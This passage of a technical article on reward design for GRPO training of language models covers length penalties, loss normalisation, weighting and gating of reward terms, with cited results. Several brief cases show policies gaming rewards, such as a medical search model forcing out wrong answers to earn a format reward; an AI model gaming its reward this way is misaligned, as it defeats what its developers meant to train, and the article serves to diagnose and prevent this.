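| With cosine term | 33.7 | 463 | 9.5 | 9 |
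| With Kimi term | 35.9 | 423 | 13.3 | 98 |
| With trained conciseness score | 42.5 | 597 | 16.4 | 425 |

At nine tokens, the Llama model wrote little more than a boxed answer. It scored 25.8% on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%. In the Qwen run with the cosine term, the training reward kept rising while the length collapsed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the problem. The method in the last row uses a separate model to judge conciseness and rewards it only when the answer is correct.

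Some failures are also visible in the reward. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model with a penalty that adapts to difficulty, reward and length both fell sharply. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar sudden drop in length and accuracy and links it to groups in which the rewards barely vary.

A length penalty can even eventually make outputs longer. He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the reward correctness − L/L_max. Answers at first became shorter without losing accuracy, but the average length later rose again, mostly because wrong answers grew longer. He et al. suspect that the continued penalty damaged the model's ability to finish a solution, which left it producing incoherent text. The opposite reward, correctness + L/L_max, made outputs longer, but the added text became increasingly repetitive in the later stages.

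### Prices that adapt to difficulty

A common remedy is to charge less for hard problems. The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) multiplies the price by the solve rate, the share of the group's rollouts that are correct:

R = correctness − c · L · max(solve rate, 1/G)

G is the number of rollouts, and the minimum of 1/G keeps a small charge on problems that nobody in the group solved. Under the assumed curve, the best length and the solve rate settle where

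L = T ln(1 + 1/(cT))

With the same base length penalty of 0.000075, the model uses 2,663 tokens on the easy problem and reaches 84% accuracy. On the problem with T = 8,000, it uses 7,847 tokens and its accuracy rises from 30% to 56%. On the problem with T = 12,000, it no longer gives up.

Much of this improvement comes from lowering the penalty. A flat penalty of 0.000044 would use the same total number of tokens on the first two problems, with an average accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 70.0% under ALP. A flat penalty can't do worse on this measure, because it moves tokens to whichever problem gains more from them. An adaptive penalty makes sense if solving a hard problem is worth more than solving an easy one, or if training under a flat penalty ends in collapse. But it doesn't protect problems that the policy never solves, because when every rollout is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard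 deviation cancels the reduction in the penalty.

Several designs from 2026 also scale the length penalty by the solve rate. *PACE* (2026) bases the penalty on the group's shortest and longest outputs. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a soft penalty near the maximum length and, for correct answers, multiplies it by a power of the solve rate. With a power of 1 and a solve rate of 25%, a long correct answer receives a quarter of the usual penalty. Truncated outputs always receive the full penalty, so the model can't use the reduction to keep generating until the limit. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, combine solve-rate scaling with a comparison of lengths among correct answers only. They report about 60% fewer tokens on GSM8K and over 20% fewer on the 2025 AIME, with equal or better accuracy.

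CARE, a method by He and colleagues, uses the accuracy of each group of rollouts to decide whether to favor longer or shorter answers. It sorts 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight. It subtracts L/L_max from every rollout's reward if the shorter half is more accurate, and adds it if the longer half is. If the halves tie, CARE drops the length term, so it doesn't reward short answers when the whole group is wrong. The table shows averages over three competition tests and MATH-500. DAST is another length penalty that adapts to difficulty.

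| Method | 1.7B accuracy | Tokens | 4B accuracy | Tokens | 8B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.1 | 11,586 | 52.7 | 11,078 | 52.9 | 11,200 |
| Correctness only | 41.2 | 9,049 | 54.8 | 7,767 | 58.6 | 8,371 |
| ALP | 42.3 | 9,862 | 54.9 | 7,389 | 58.8 | 8,292 |
| DAST | 38.6 | 11,938 | 44.1 | 11,811 | 57.0 | 9,350 |
| CARE | 43.8 | 8,154 | 57.4 | 6,907 | 59.6 | 7,707 |

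CARE has the best average accuracy and uses the fewest tokens at every model size. Most of the saving, however, came without any length term. The 4B model used 30% fewer tokens after training on correctness alone, and with CARE it used 11% fewer than that. All the runs stopped rollouts at 6,144 tokens, well below the roughly 11,000 the model used on the tests before training, so the cap probably acted as a hard limit on length. ALP barely differs from plain GRPO at the two larger sizes.

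CARE's signal is also noisy. When He and colleagues recalculated the direction from 4 of the 16 rollouts, it matched the full group's direction only about half the time, excluding ties. With 8 rollouts, it matched about 74% of the time. In small groups, many of the length adjustments are therefore likely to be in the wrong direction.

Budgets for individual problems have an even weaker record. *The Halt Vector* (2026) found that they achieved little in training, although its data had made them look necessary. Correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones, and a single limit gave no useful signal on about 52% of problems. On AMC competition problems, a single penalty cut the average length from 6,280 tokens to 5,911, while accuracy went from 81.3% to 80.3%. The best version with separate budgets used 5,996 tokens and scored 83.0%. Another, trained on the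 full data, saved almost no tokens and scored 79.2%.

The penalty per token can also change during training. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues argue that fixed penalties are hard to tune and do not adapt as the policy changes, so they treat length as a constraint. The standard version of this approach raises the penalty when the average output is longer than the target and lowers it when the average is shorter. If the average is 9,000 tokens, the target is 4,000 and the adjustment rate is one billionth per token, the penalty rises by 0.000005. The developer then chooses a target length, which is easier to relate to a budget than a penalty is.

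*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a length penalty unevenly among the steps of the reasoning. Its outputs averaged 3,486 tokens, compared with 4,676 when the same kind of penalty was spread evenly, and both versions scored 53.4%. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt accuracy on AIME. *QLPO* (2026) shortens outputs without changing the reward, by changing which rollouts enter the group.

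It is still unclear how much the choice of formula matters. *DLER* tested a hard limit, a cosine penalty and two other designs with the same improved training recipe. Changing the penalty moved models along a single trade-off between accuracy and length, and the hard limit matched or beat the more complicated formulas. It also took much less training time, since rollouts stopped at the limit. A hard limit is therefore a sensible first attempt, and a more elaborate penalty is worth using only if it gives higher accuracy at the same average length.

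### The length incentive in GRPO's loss

Outputs can grow even when the reward has no length term. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the original GRPO loss, which divides each rollout's total by its number of tokens. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so each token in a long rollout has less effect on the update. Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, with advantages of +1 and −1. The shorter correct rollout is reinforced more per token than the longer one, while the longer wrong rollout is penalized less per token than the shorter one, so wrong answers can get longer during training.

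| Rollout | Push per token, original GRPO | Push per token, divided by the group's 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +0.0020 | +0.0002 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.0020 | −0.0002 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.0005 | −0.0002 |

The original loss favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones. If one wrong answer is four times as long as another, each of its tokens is discouraged only a quarter as strongly. A policy that is mostly wrong therefore tends to write longer wrong answers. In support of this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

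Dr. GRPO, the correction by Liu and colleagues, divides every rollout by the same constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. They compared it with the original loss on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Output length rose with the reward under both losses, but with the original it kept rising after the reward had nearly levelled off. Wrong answers on the test problems were also considerably longer with the original loss, while accuracy was about the same with both. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as in the last column of the table. This added only one point on AIME, but the team found that training was more stable and length grew more steadily.

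Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked, including the code for *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Some of the growth in length that researchers had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning may therefore have come from the loss. A developer whose model's outputs are getting longer should check the code for this division before adding a length penalty.

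Removing the division doesn't keep outputs short. In experiments by Nohara and colleagues, the unpenalized Qwen model averaged more than 12,000 tokens even though it already used the averaging from *DAPO*. *Cliff* (2026) offers an explanation. If every token carries its rollout's full advantage, GRPO lengthens outputs only when the correct answers in a group are longer, on average, than the wrong ones.

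## Choosing the weights of a sum

A length penalty is usually one of several terms in the reward, so the designer has to decide how much it counts relative to the others. The designer can do this by multiplying each term by a weight, as in the photograph example at the start. GRPO then divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which changes how much each term counts.

### From written weights to effective weights

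Suppose the reward is a sum of terms, and term k has weight wₖ. Within one group, let σₖ be the standard deviation of term k and σ_R the standard deviation of the whole reward. Let zₖ be a rollout's score on term k, minus the group's mean for that term, divided by σₖ. The rollout's reward then differs from the group's mean by the sum of wₖσₖzₖ over all the terms. Dividing by σ_R gives the advantage:

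A = Σ (wₖσₖ / σ_R) · zₖ

The part in brackets is the term's effective weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally. Doubling a term's spread within the group increases its influence relative to the other terms as much as doubling its weight does. If every rollout in the group gets the same score on a term, that term has no influence, whatever its weight.

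The table applies the formula to the four rollouts in the photograph example. The last column assumes the two correct answers were wrong and everything else stayed the same.

| Term | Written weight | Spread in the group | Effective weight | Effective weight if all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0 |
| Localisation | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
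| Length | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

In the original group, localisation has half the written weight of correctness but less than a third of its effective weight. When correctness drops out, the other three terms become about two and a half times as strong.

The divisor σ_R also depends on whether the terms rise and fall together, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out. Suppose a group has two long correct answers and two short wrong ones, and short answers earn a bonus. With a bonus of 0.9, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A bonus of 0.1 gives the same advantages, but a bonus of 1.1 flips all four signs. In this group, any bonus below 1 has no effect on the update, and any bonus above 1 reverses it. *CorrGRPO* proposes a different divisor that keeps the correlations between terms and ignores their scales.

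### How a small bonus can take over a group

A small bonus can determine the advantages in a group of wrong answers, just as a tiny length penalty can. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.1 for being short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.043. The advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as if the short rollout had earned 1 for a correct answer.

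The same bonus does much less when correctness varies. If one rollout is correct and one of the wrong ones earns the bonus, its advantage is only 0.24 higher than those of the other wrong answers. In the all-wrong group, the difference is 2.31. A weight of 0.1 therefore protects correctness least on hard prompts. At a success rate of 5%, 66% of groups of eight are all wrong, and in those groups the secondary terms determine the whole update. (When every answer is right, ranking them by length or format is often what the designer wants.)

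Girgis and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation where an agent must reach a goal on a grid and avoid lava tiles. When they added the terms before normalising, a lava weight of 0.01, the smallest nonzero weight they tried, already reduced lava visits nearly to the minimum, so larger weights could change little.

They also trained a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to drive in simulation. One reward had weights of 0.8 for staying in the drivable area, 0.1 for avoiding collisions, 0.05 for driving in the right direction, and 0.05 for a mixture of progress, comfort and similar measures. After GRPO, the share of scenes in which the car stayed in the drivable area fell from 79% to 64%, while the progress score rose from 0.84 to 0.97. Girgis and colleagues attribute such results to mismatched scales, which give more influence to the terms that vary most. The first three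 scores are pass or fail, so they are often identical within a group, and the mixture then determines the update despite its small weight.

A similar problem can arise within a single graded term. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) rewards a model for recommending items, using the share of people who named them. If a group's only hit is an item that one person in 40 named, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoided this. On another model, with a control on length, dividing within each group did not cause this problem and even helped.

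Dropping the division altogether, as Dr. GRPO does, also shrinks the small bonus back to its written size, but it makes hard prompts count for less. In the toy policy from the beginning, the average update was p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into √(p(1 − p)). With the division, the average update for a prompt with a 5% success rate is 44% as large as for a prompt with a 50% success rate, compared with 19% without it. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents this as a choice between the two goals and treats neither version as correct for every purpose.

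### GDPO: normalising each term separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) proposes normalising the terms before adding them. The method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, computes advantages in three steps.

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation for that term.
2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add the results.
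3. Normalise these sums over the whole batch of prompts.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds terms. Without it, some training runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO discards information about which terms a rollout satisfied. They give an example with two rollouts and two equally weighted pass-or-fail terms.

| Total rewards | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
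|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

(The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because this standard deviation divides by one less than the number of rollouts.) GRPO gives the same advantages in all three cases, while GDPO gives advantages of larger magnitude when one rollout satisfies both terms and the other satisfies neither.

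In larger groups, GDPO can also give different advantages to rollouts with equal totals. Suppose the first of four rollouts satisfies only term one, the second and third satisfy only term two, and the fourth satisfies neither. Using the population standard deviation, GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.58, while GDPO gives the first +0.73 and the next two +0.42 each, because fewer rollouts satisfied term one.

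But GDPO can still lose differences between rollouts. Liu and colleagues give an example of three rollouts, where the first two satisfy only one term and the third satisfies only the other. They write that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores cancel, so every advantage is zero. Unequal weights would separate these rollouts under GRPO as well, so the loss of information matters most for rewards made of equally weighted pass-or-fail terms.

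GDPO's treatment of weights probably matters more in practice. In the all-wrong group, the short rollout's normalised length score is +1.73, and multiplying it by its weight of 0.1 gives 0.17, a tenth of what a lone correct answer would get. This works only if the weight is applied after that normalisation. If the code for the length term returns 0.1 instead of 1, normalisation erases the difference.

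The first experiment trained small Qwen models to call software tools. The format score was 0 or 1, and the correctness score ran from −3 to 3. The table gives averages over five runs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
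| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

For the model with 3 billion parameters, GDPO raised accuracy from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%, compared with GRPO.

The 0% result shows the risk of dropping the division without adjusting the weights. The likely cause is the difference in scale between the format and correctness terms. Without the division, the only valid output in a group of four gets +0.75 from the format term, while the only fully correct call among completely wrong ones gets +4.5 from the correctness term. With the division, if all four outputs tie on correctness, the only valid one gets +1.73 however small the format term is. The model may therefore have been learning the format through the same amplification that makes a stray length bonus dangerous.

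The second experiment used mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The averages cover five tests.

| Model | Method | AIME accuracy | Average accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Before | 29.8% | 51.7% | 63.1% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 51.8% | 4.0% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 55.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Before | 55.4% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
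| | GRPO | 50.2% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Before | 63.7% | 71.8% | 33.4% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 70.6% | 1.2% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 70.9% | 0.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every comparison, but its lead in average accuracy was large only for the smallest model, whose GRPO run began to deteriorate after about 400 steps. For the other two models, the lead was half a point or less. Every model's AIME accuracy fell below its original level under both methods.

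On programming problems with three reward terms, GDPO and GRPO passed almost the same share of tests (62.0% and 61.9%, averaged over four test sets). Fewer of GDPO's outputs exceeded the length limit (12.1% against 15.5%), and less of its code failed to compile or run.

### When changing a weight changes little

GDPO makes the weights more meaningful within each group, but changing them may still have little effect. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the results on AIME, where answers were longest before training.

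| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO answers over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO answers over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed the share of long answers, which had been 85.6% before training. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise the easier term whatever the weights are. Both methods reached nearly full scores for length within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped.

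A simple calculation suggests why a length weight of 0.5 was still too high to make a difference. Suppose a long answer is correct with probability p_long and a short one with probability p_short. The long answer receives an average reward of p_long, and the short one receives p_short plus the length weight. Shortening therefore increases the average reward whenever the length weight is larger than the resulting drop in accuracy. GRPO's accuracy on AIME fell by only about 5 points at a weight of 1, so even a weight of 0.25 is several times the average drop. At that weight, the model would keep long answers only for problems where shortening reduces accuracy by more than 25 points. Normalisation complicates the calculation, but the result is consistent with the small increase in long answers in the last row. Liu and colleagues got better control by applying the length term only to correct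 answers.

The weights mattered much more in *When Rewards Disagree*, where Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and find the times of events. Their length score falls gradually from 1 at 1,596 tokens to 0 at 4,096. The rollouts averaged 2,500 to 3,100 tokens, so the length score kept varying within groups instead of tying at 1. In the table, accuracy is the share of events whose predicted interval had an IoU of at least 0.5.

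| Method | Weights for format, task and length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 42.1% | 1,180 |
| GRPO | 1, 2, 1 | 42.9% | 931 |
| GRPO | 1, 1, 1 | 40.6% | 846 |
| GRPO | 1, 2, 4 | 37.8% | 468 |
| GDPO | 1, 1, 1 | 41.6% | 770 |

GDPO did better than GRPO at equal weights, but doubling the task weight in GRPO gave higher accuracy than switching to GDPO, though with longer answers. Li and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.3 points over three seeds for some of the GRPO runs, so these differences are probably real. They also point out that GRPO ignores the overall scale of the reward, so a designer with three terms has only two ratios to tune.

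### When separate normalisation goes wrong

Dividing each term by its own standard deviation magnifies rare events. Suppose a penalty of 1 applies to one rollout in a group of eight. The term has a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the penalised rollout gets −0.875/0.33 = −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. A correctness term that half the group satisfies gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With equal weights, a correct answer with the penalty gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, well below the −1 + 0.38 = −0.62 that a wrong answer without the penalty gets.

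Normalisation also hides how serious the fault was. The penalised rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 0.02. In an ordinary sum with half the answers correct, a penalty of 0.02 would lower the advantage by only about 0.04.

*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that seems to have failed in this way. OCRia-1 is a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes document pages, and its reward has 34 terms. Twenty-two give credit for things such as placing chart values under the right labels. The other twelve penalize faults such as repeated text, unfinished tables and more bold or italic text than the page contains. The penalty for extra bold or italic text is needed because the formatting score only checks whether the required marks are present, so without the penalty a model could raise its score by styling every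 line.

When Rangapur and colleagues normalised each term separately, the penalties gained as much influence as the scores they were supposed to protect. The policy avoided the formatting penalty by removing all formatting, so the formatting score collapsed and the overall score fell with it.

An ordinary sum had caused the opposite problem. In one run, the formatting term came to influence the ranking of rollouts the most within ten steps. The table term's influence fell by half, and the model got worse at tables. Formatting varied a lot between rollouts, while the score for the page's text barely varied and rarely decided the ranking.

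The final reward sorts the 34 terms into 16 groups called panels, each with one hand-tuned weight. The program divides these weights by their total so that they add up to one. As a side effect, splitting one panel into two lowers the weight of every other panel. When the team gave the formula score its own panel, that score's effective weight fell to a quarter. A length factor also multiplies seven of the content scores. It starts to fall when the output is about 1.5 times as long as the reference and reaches zero at about four times. Very short outputs keep at least 30% of these scores. The team did not add a direct penalty for short outputs, because such a penalty can make an empty page score better than half a page.

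As a safeguard, the program adjusts the panel weights during training. It keeps a running average S of each panel's standard deviation within groups and, after 15 steps, multiplies the panel's weight by

min(1, max(0.3, S / 0.05))

A panel keeps 60% of its weight if S is 0.03, and 30% if S is 0.015 or less. A designer can exempt a panel whose rollouts tie because the policy is stuck, since the policy still has something to learn there. The rule reduces the weight of panels that hardly vary, whereas separate normalisation amplifies them. But it never reduces the weight of a panel that varies too much, so the designer still has to limit a term like formatting by tuning its weight by hand.

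Rangapur and colleagues also designed a more cautious form of separate normalisation. It leaves out the penalties, sets a minimum for the standard deviation, limits extreme values and blends the result with the ordinary advantage. On stored groups of rollouts, it removed the extra influence of the penalties and increased the influence of charts and tables. They have not yet trained a model with it.

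Verma reports four unsuccessful runs with separate normalisation on a search agent whose reward combined answer quality, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma attributes the failures to correlation between the terms. Rollouts that search well tend to use evidence well, but they also cost more, so rewarding better answers conflicts with rewarding lower cost. The same conflict exists in an ordinary sum, but separate normalisation can make it worse by giving a small cost term as much spread as answer quality. If the two terms are then weighted equally and vary together perfectly, they cancel.

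These runs don't provide enough data to test this explanation. Verma gives no best score for the first two runs, the third ran out of memory around step 213, and the fourth stopped around step 250 without learning. Only the first used plain separate normalisation on the original five parts, as the later runs also changed the parts or how they were combined. Verma developed this method independently of NVIDIA's and does not present the runs as a test of GDPO.

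### Weights that adjust during training

The best weights may also change as the policy improves. *GD²PO* (2026), which builds on GDPO, reports that the share of rollouts whose reward terms conflict changes during training. In tool calling, this share was higher early on with three terms than with two. GD²PO filters out these rollouts. *GPDPO* (2026) criticises such filtering because a rollout that is above the group's average on some terms and below it on others may still be clearly better than another rollout in the group. It compares rollouts in pairs to recover that information.

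Li and colleagues' method, Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB), calculates new weights for every group. It ignores terms on which all the responses in the group score the same and measures the correlations between the rest. It then chooses weights that add up to one and minimise the variance of the weighted sum of the normalised terms. Terms that are positively correlated with each other each get less weight, and a term that is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the others gets more. If format and correctness have a correlation of 0.5 and length is uncorrelated with both, format and correctness each get a weight of 0.29 and length gets 0.43. GRAB applies these weights to the original scores and normalises the sum as GRPO does.

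On the video test above, GRAB reached 43.4% accuracy with 579 tokens per answer, compared with 42.9% and 931 tokens for the best fixed weights. The gain in accuracy is only half a point, but the answers are 38% shorter. GRAB also removes the need to try many fixed weights. However, the designer cannot specify that correctness matters most. In groups where all three terms varied, GRAB gave length an average weight of 0.46 and the task 0.39. When only two terms vary, it always weights them equally. If only length varies, the final normalisation still amplifies it, so GRAB does not solve the all-wrong group problem.

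Girgis and colleagues let the designer set target rates instead of weights. In their driving experiment, the car should meet each safety rule at least 99% of the time. After each batch, the program raises the weight of any rule the car breaks too often and lowers the weight of any rule it keeps often enough. The weights always add up to one. This extends the idea of treating length as a constraint to several terms at once. The table gives the overall driving score, from 0 to 1, in scenes recorded from real traffic. Before reinforcement learning, the score was 0.651.

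| Weights | Terms added first | Terms normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Hand-set | 0.463 | 0.623 |
| Adjusted to meet targets | 0.743 | 0.774 |

Normalising the terms before adding them helped in every row, but only the adjusted weights improved on the starting model. On a harder set of synthetic scenes, only adjusted weights combined with normalising first beat the starting score (0.516 against 0.444). When the program added the terms before normalising, it eventually put nearly all the weight on staying in the drivable area. The car still missed that target, and its progress score kept rising for much of the run.

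On GSM8K, the targets covered correctness, format and whole-number answers, and the main reward was for short answers. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 88.7% accuracy with an average of 257 tokens per answer, compared with 76.8% and 127 tokens under GDPO. At 3 billion parameters, the two methods produced answers of similar length, and the accuracy gap was smaller, at 80.2% against 77.0%. Much of the difference at the larger size may therefore come from allowing longer answers.

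Target rates suit rules that the policy can learn to follow almost every time. They are harder to set for correctness, because nobody knows in advance what accuracy the policy can reach. If the target is too high, the weight on correctness keeps rising and the other terms have less and less influence.

### A procedure for setting and checking weights

No published method removes the need to check what the weights do. The following procedure needs only a scoring program, some rollouts from the starting policy and a few short training runs.

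1. Put each term on a scale from 0 to 1 and keep its weight outside the function that computes it. The designer can then compare spreads between terms, and separate normalisation won't erase the weights.

2. Express each secondary weight as a price in correct answers. If bringing an answer under the token limit is worth losing at most 2 percentage points of accuracy, a pass-or-fail length term should have a weight of about 0.02. A weight of 0.5 would mean accepting a loss of up to 50 points.

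3. Sample groups from the starting policy and calculate each term's effective weight, wₖσₖ/σ_R. Do this separately for groups with mixed correctness, groups with no correct answers and groups with only correct answers. An average over all of them can hide a term that takes over the hard prompts.

4. Decide what the secondary terms should do when correctness ties. *DAPO*'s rule of discarding such groups removes their influence, but also any useful lesson about format. A minimum for σ_R keeps a weaker version of it. With a minimum of 0.25, the advantages for rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 shrink to +0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, while a group with one correct answer in four is unaffected, because its standard deviation is 0.43. The designer should test such a minimum in a short run first.

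5. If the terms need separate normalisation, leave rare penalties out of it and add them at their written size. Then check a group in which only one rollout has a penalty. A correct answer with a minor fault should still rank above a wrong answer without one, unless the fault makes the output unusable.

6. Run short trials with each important weight halved and doubled. If the behaviour doesn't change, the term may already tie in most groups, or the weight may be far above the price at which the policy would choose differently. Further small adjustments are then unlikely to help, and the designer should change the term itself or try a much smaller weight.

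7. During training, record each term's raw score, its spread and its effective weight from the first step. In the OCRia-1 run, formatting took over within ten steps, early enough to stop the run cheaply. A total reward that rises while correctness falls is a reason to stop and look at the rollouts.

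## Paying some terms only when the answer is correct

Even with well-chosen weights, a sum gives a wrong answer credit for being short or neatly laid out, and on hard prompts that credit can decide the whole update. A designer can prevent this with a gate, a rule that pays a secondary term only if the answer is correct. (The validity check described earlier works the other way round, paying for correctness only if the format is valid.)

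### Gates, products and penalties

Suppose c is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, and q is 1 if the output obeys some rule, such as a token limit, and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares six ways of combining c and q. Those that put a weight on q use 0.6. In the smooth gate, σ(c) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−c)).

| Method | Reward | Correct, breaks the rule | Half right, obeys it | Wrong, obeys it | Highest of the three |
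|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | c + 0.6q | 1 | 1.10 | 0.60 | Half right |
| Hard gate | c, plus 0.6q if c = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Correct |
| Threshold | c, plus 0.6q if c ≥ 0.5 | 1 | 1.10 | 0 | Half right |
| Product | c · q | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | Half right |
| Smooth gate | c + 0.6 · c · σ(c) · q | 1 | 0.69 | 0 | Correct |
| Priority penalty | c − 10(1 − q) | −9 | 0.50 | 0 | Half right |

All six methods give their highest reward to a correct answer that obeys the rule, but they score imperfect answers differently. The product gives no reward to a correct answer that breaks the rule. The priority penalty scores such an answer far below a wrong one, which makes sense only if the rule matters more than the task.

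These differences also affect the advantages, as the next table shows for the four rollouts in the photograph example. The gated sum multiplies correctness by 1 + 0.5 · box overlap + 0.2 · format − 0.1 · length, and the product multiplies correctness by box overlap alone.

| Rollout | Plain sum | Gated sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, good box | +1.21 | +1.23 | +1.68 |
| B: correct, poor box | +0.66 | +0.73 | −0.15 |
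| C: wrong, fair box | −0.51 | −0.98 | −0.76 |
| D: wrong, no overlap | −1.36 | −0.98 | −0.76 |

With the gated sum, C gets no credit for its box. With the product, training makes B less likely even though its answer is right. That may be right if a correct answer with a poor box is probably a guess, but it is harsh if the policy is just learning to draw boxes.

### Gating the format term

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *QuarkMedSearch*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to answer Chinese medical questions that take many web searches. They compared two rewards. The first added a format score to the correctness score whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily, but correctness fluctuated without improving. The model had learned to force out an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of context, because that was enough to earn the format reward.

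The second reward gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.8 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and 0 for any wrong answer. Correctness and format improved together under this reward. Lin and colleagues compare the two rewards only with training curves, so the size of the effect is unclear. Reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised the model's score on their own 140-question test from 52.2% to 55.7%, but they give no test score for the ungated version.

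### Gating the length term

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who developed GDPO, tested gating the length reward on correctness. In their earlier runs, any answer within 4,000 tokens earned one point for length, but in the gated runs the answer also had to be correct. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with AIME separate from the average of the other four mathematics tests.

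| Method | Length point for | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over limit | Accuracy, other tests | Over limit, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 71.1% | 46.4% |
| GRPO | Any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 72.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO | Correct short answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 72.1% | 6.0% |
| GDPO | Any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct short answers | 57.7% | 12.3% | 73.5% | 3.1% |

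The gate raised AIME accuracy under both methods but also led to many more long answers. GDPO with the gate was the only combination that beat the starting model on AIME. Under GRPO, the gate slightly lowered accuracy on the other tests, so average accuracy over all five stayed the same.

Reducing the length weight is a simpler alternative, and under GRPO it worked better. With an ungated weight of 0.25, GRPO reached the same 53.3% on AIME with only 4.9% of answers over the limit. GDPO with that weight reached 54.7% with 3.9% over the limit. Compared with that run, using the gate with GDPO added 3 points of accuracy but produced about three times as many long answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of this size could come from a few of them, even though the team sampled 16 answers to each.

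GDPO probably controls length better here because, when only one answer in a group is correct, the advantage it assigns depends on whether that answer is short or long. Suppose one of four rollouts is correct. GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 1 (long) or 2 (short). GDPO, before its batch step, gives +1.73 if the answer is long and +3.46 if it is short, because the short answer scores above the group average on both terms.

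Wang and colleagues also tested a gate, using their trained conciseness score. Their reward is

R = correctness × [1 + α · conciseness · (s + d)]

α is a weight, and s falls from 1 to 0.37 during training. d rises from 1 to 2.72 with the share of correct responses in the group, so easy problems get a larger bonus for conciseness. Replacing the gate with a weighted sum lowered correctness on validation problems by 9.8%, and removing both s and d lowered it by 8.3%.

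With a bonus this large, a sum could reward a concise wrong answer more than a wordy correct one. On a problem that the policy rarely solves, s + d is about 2 at the start of training. With α = 1, a correct answer with a conciseness score of 0.1 receives 1.2. If the sum used the same multiplier, a wrong answer with a perfect conciseness score would receive 2.

### How a gate changes the price of brevity

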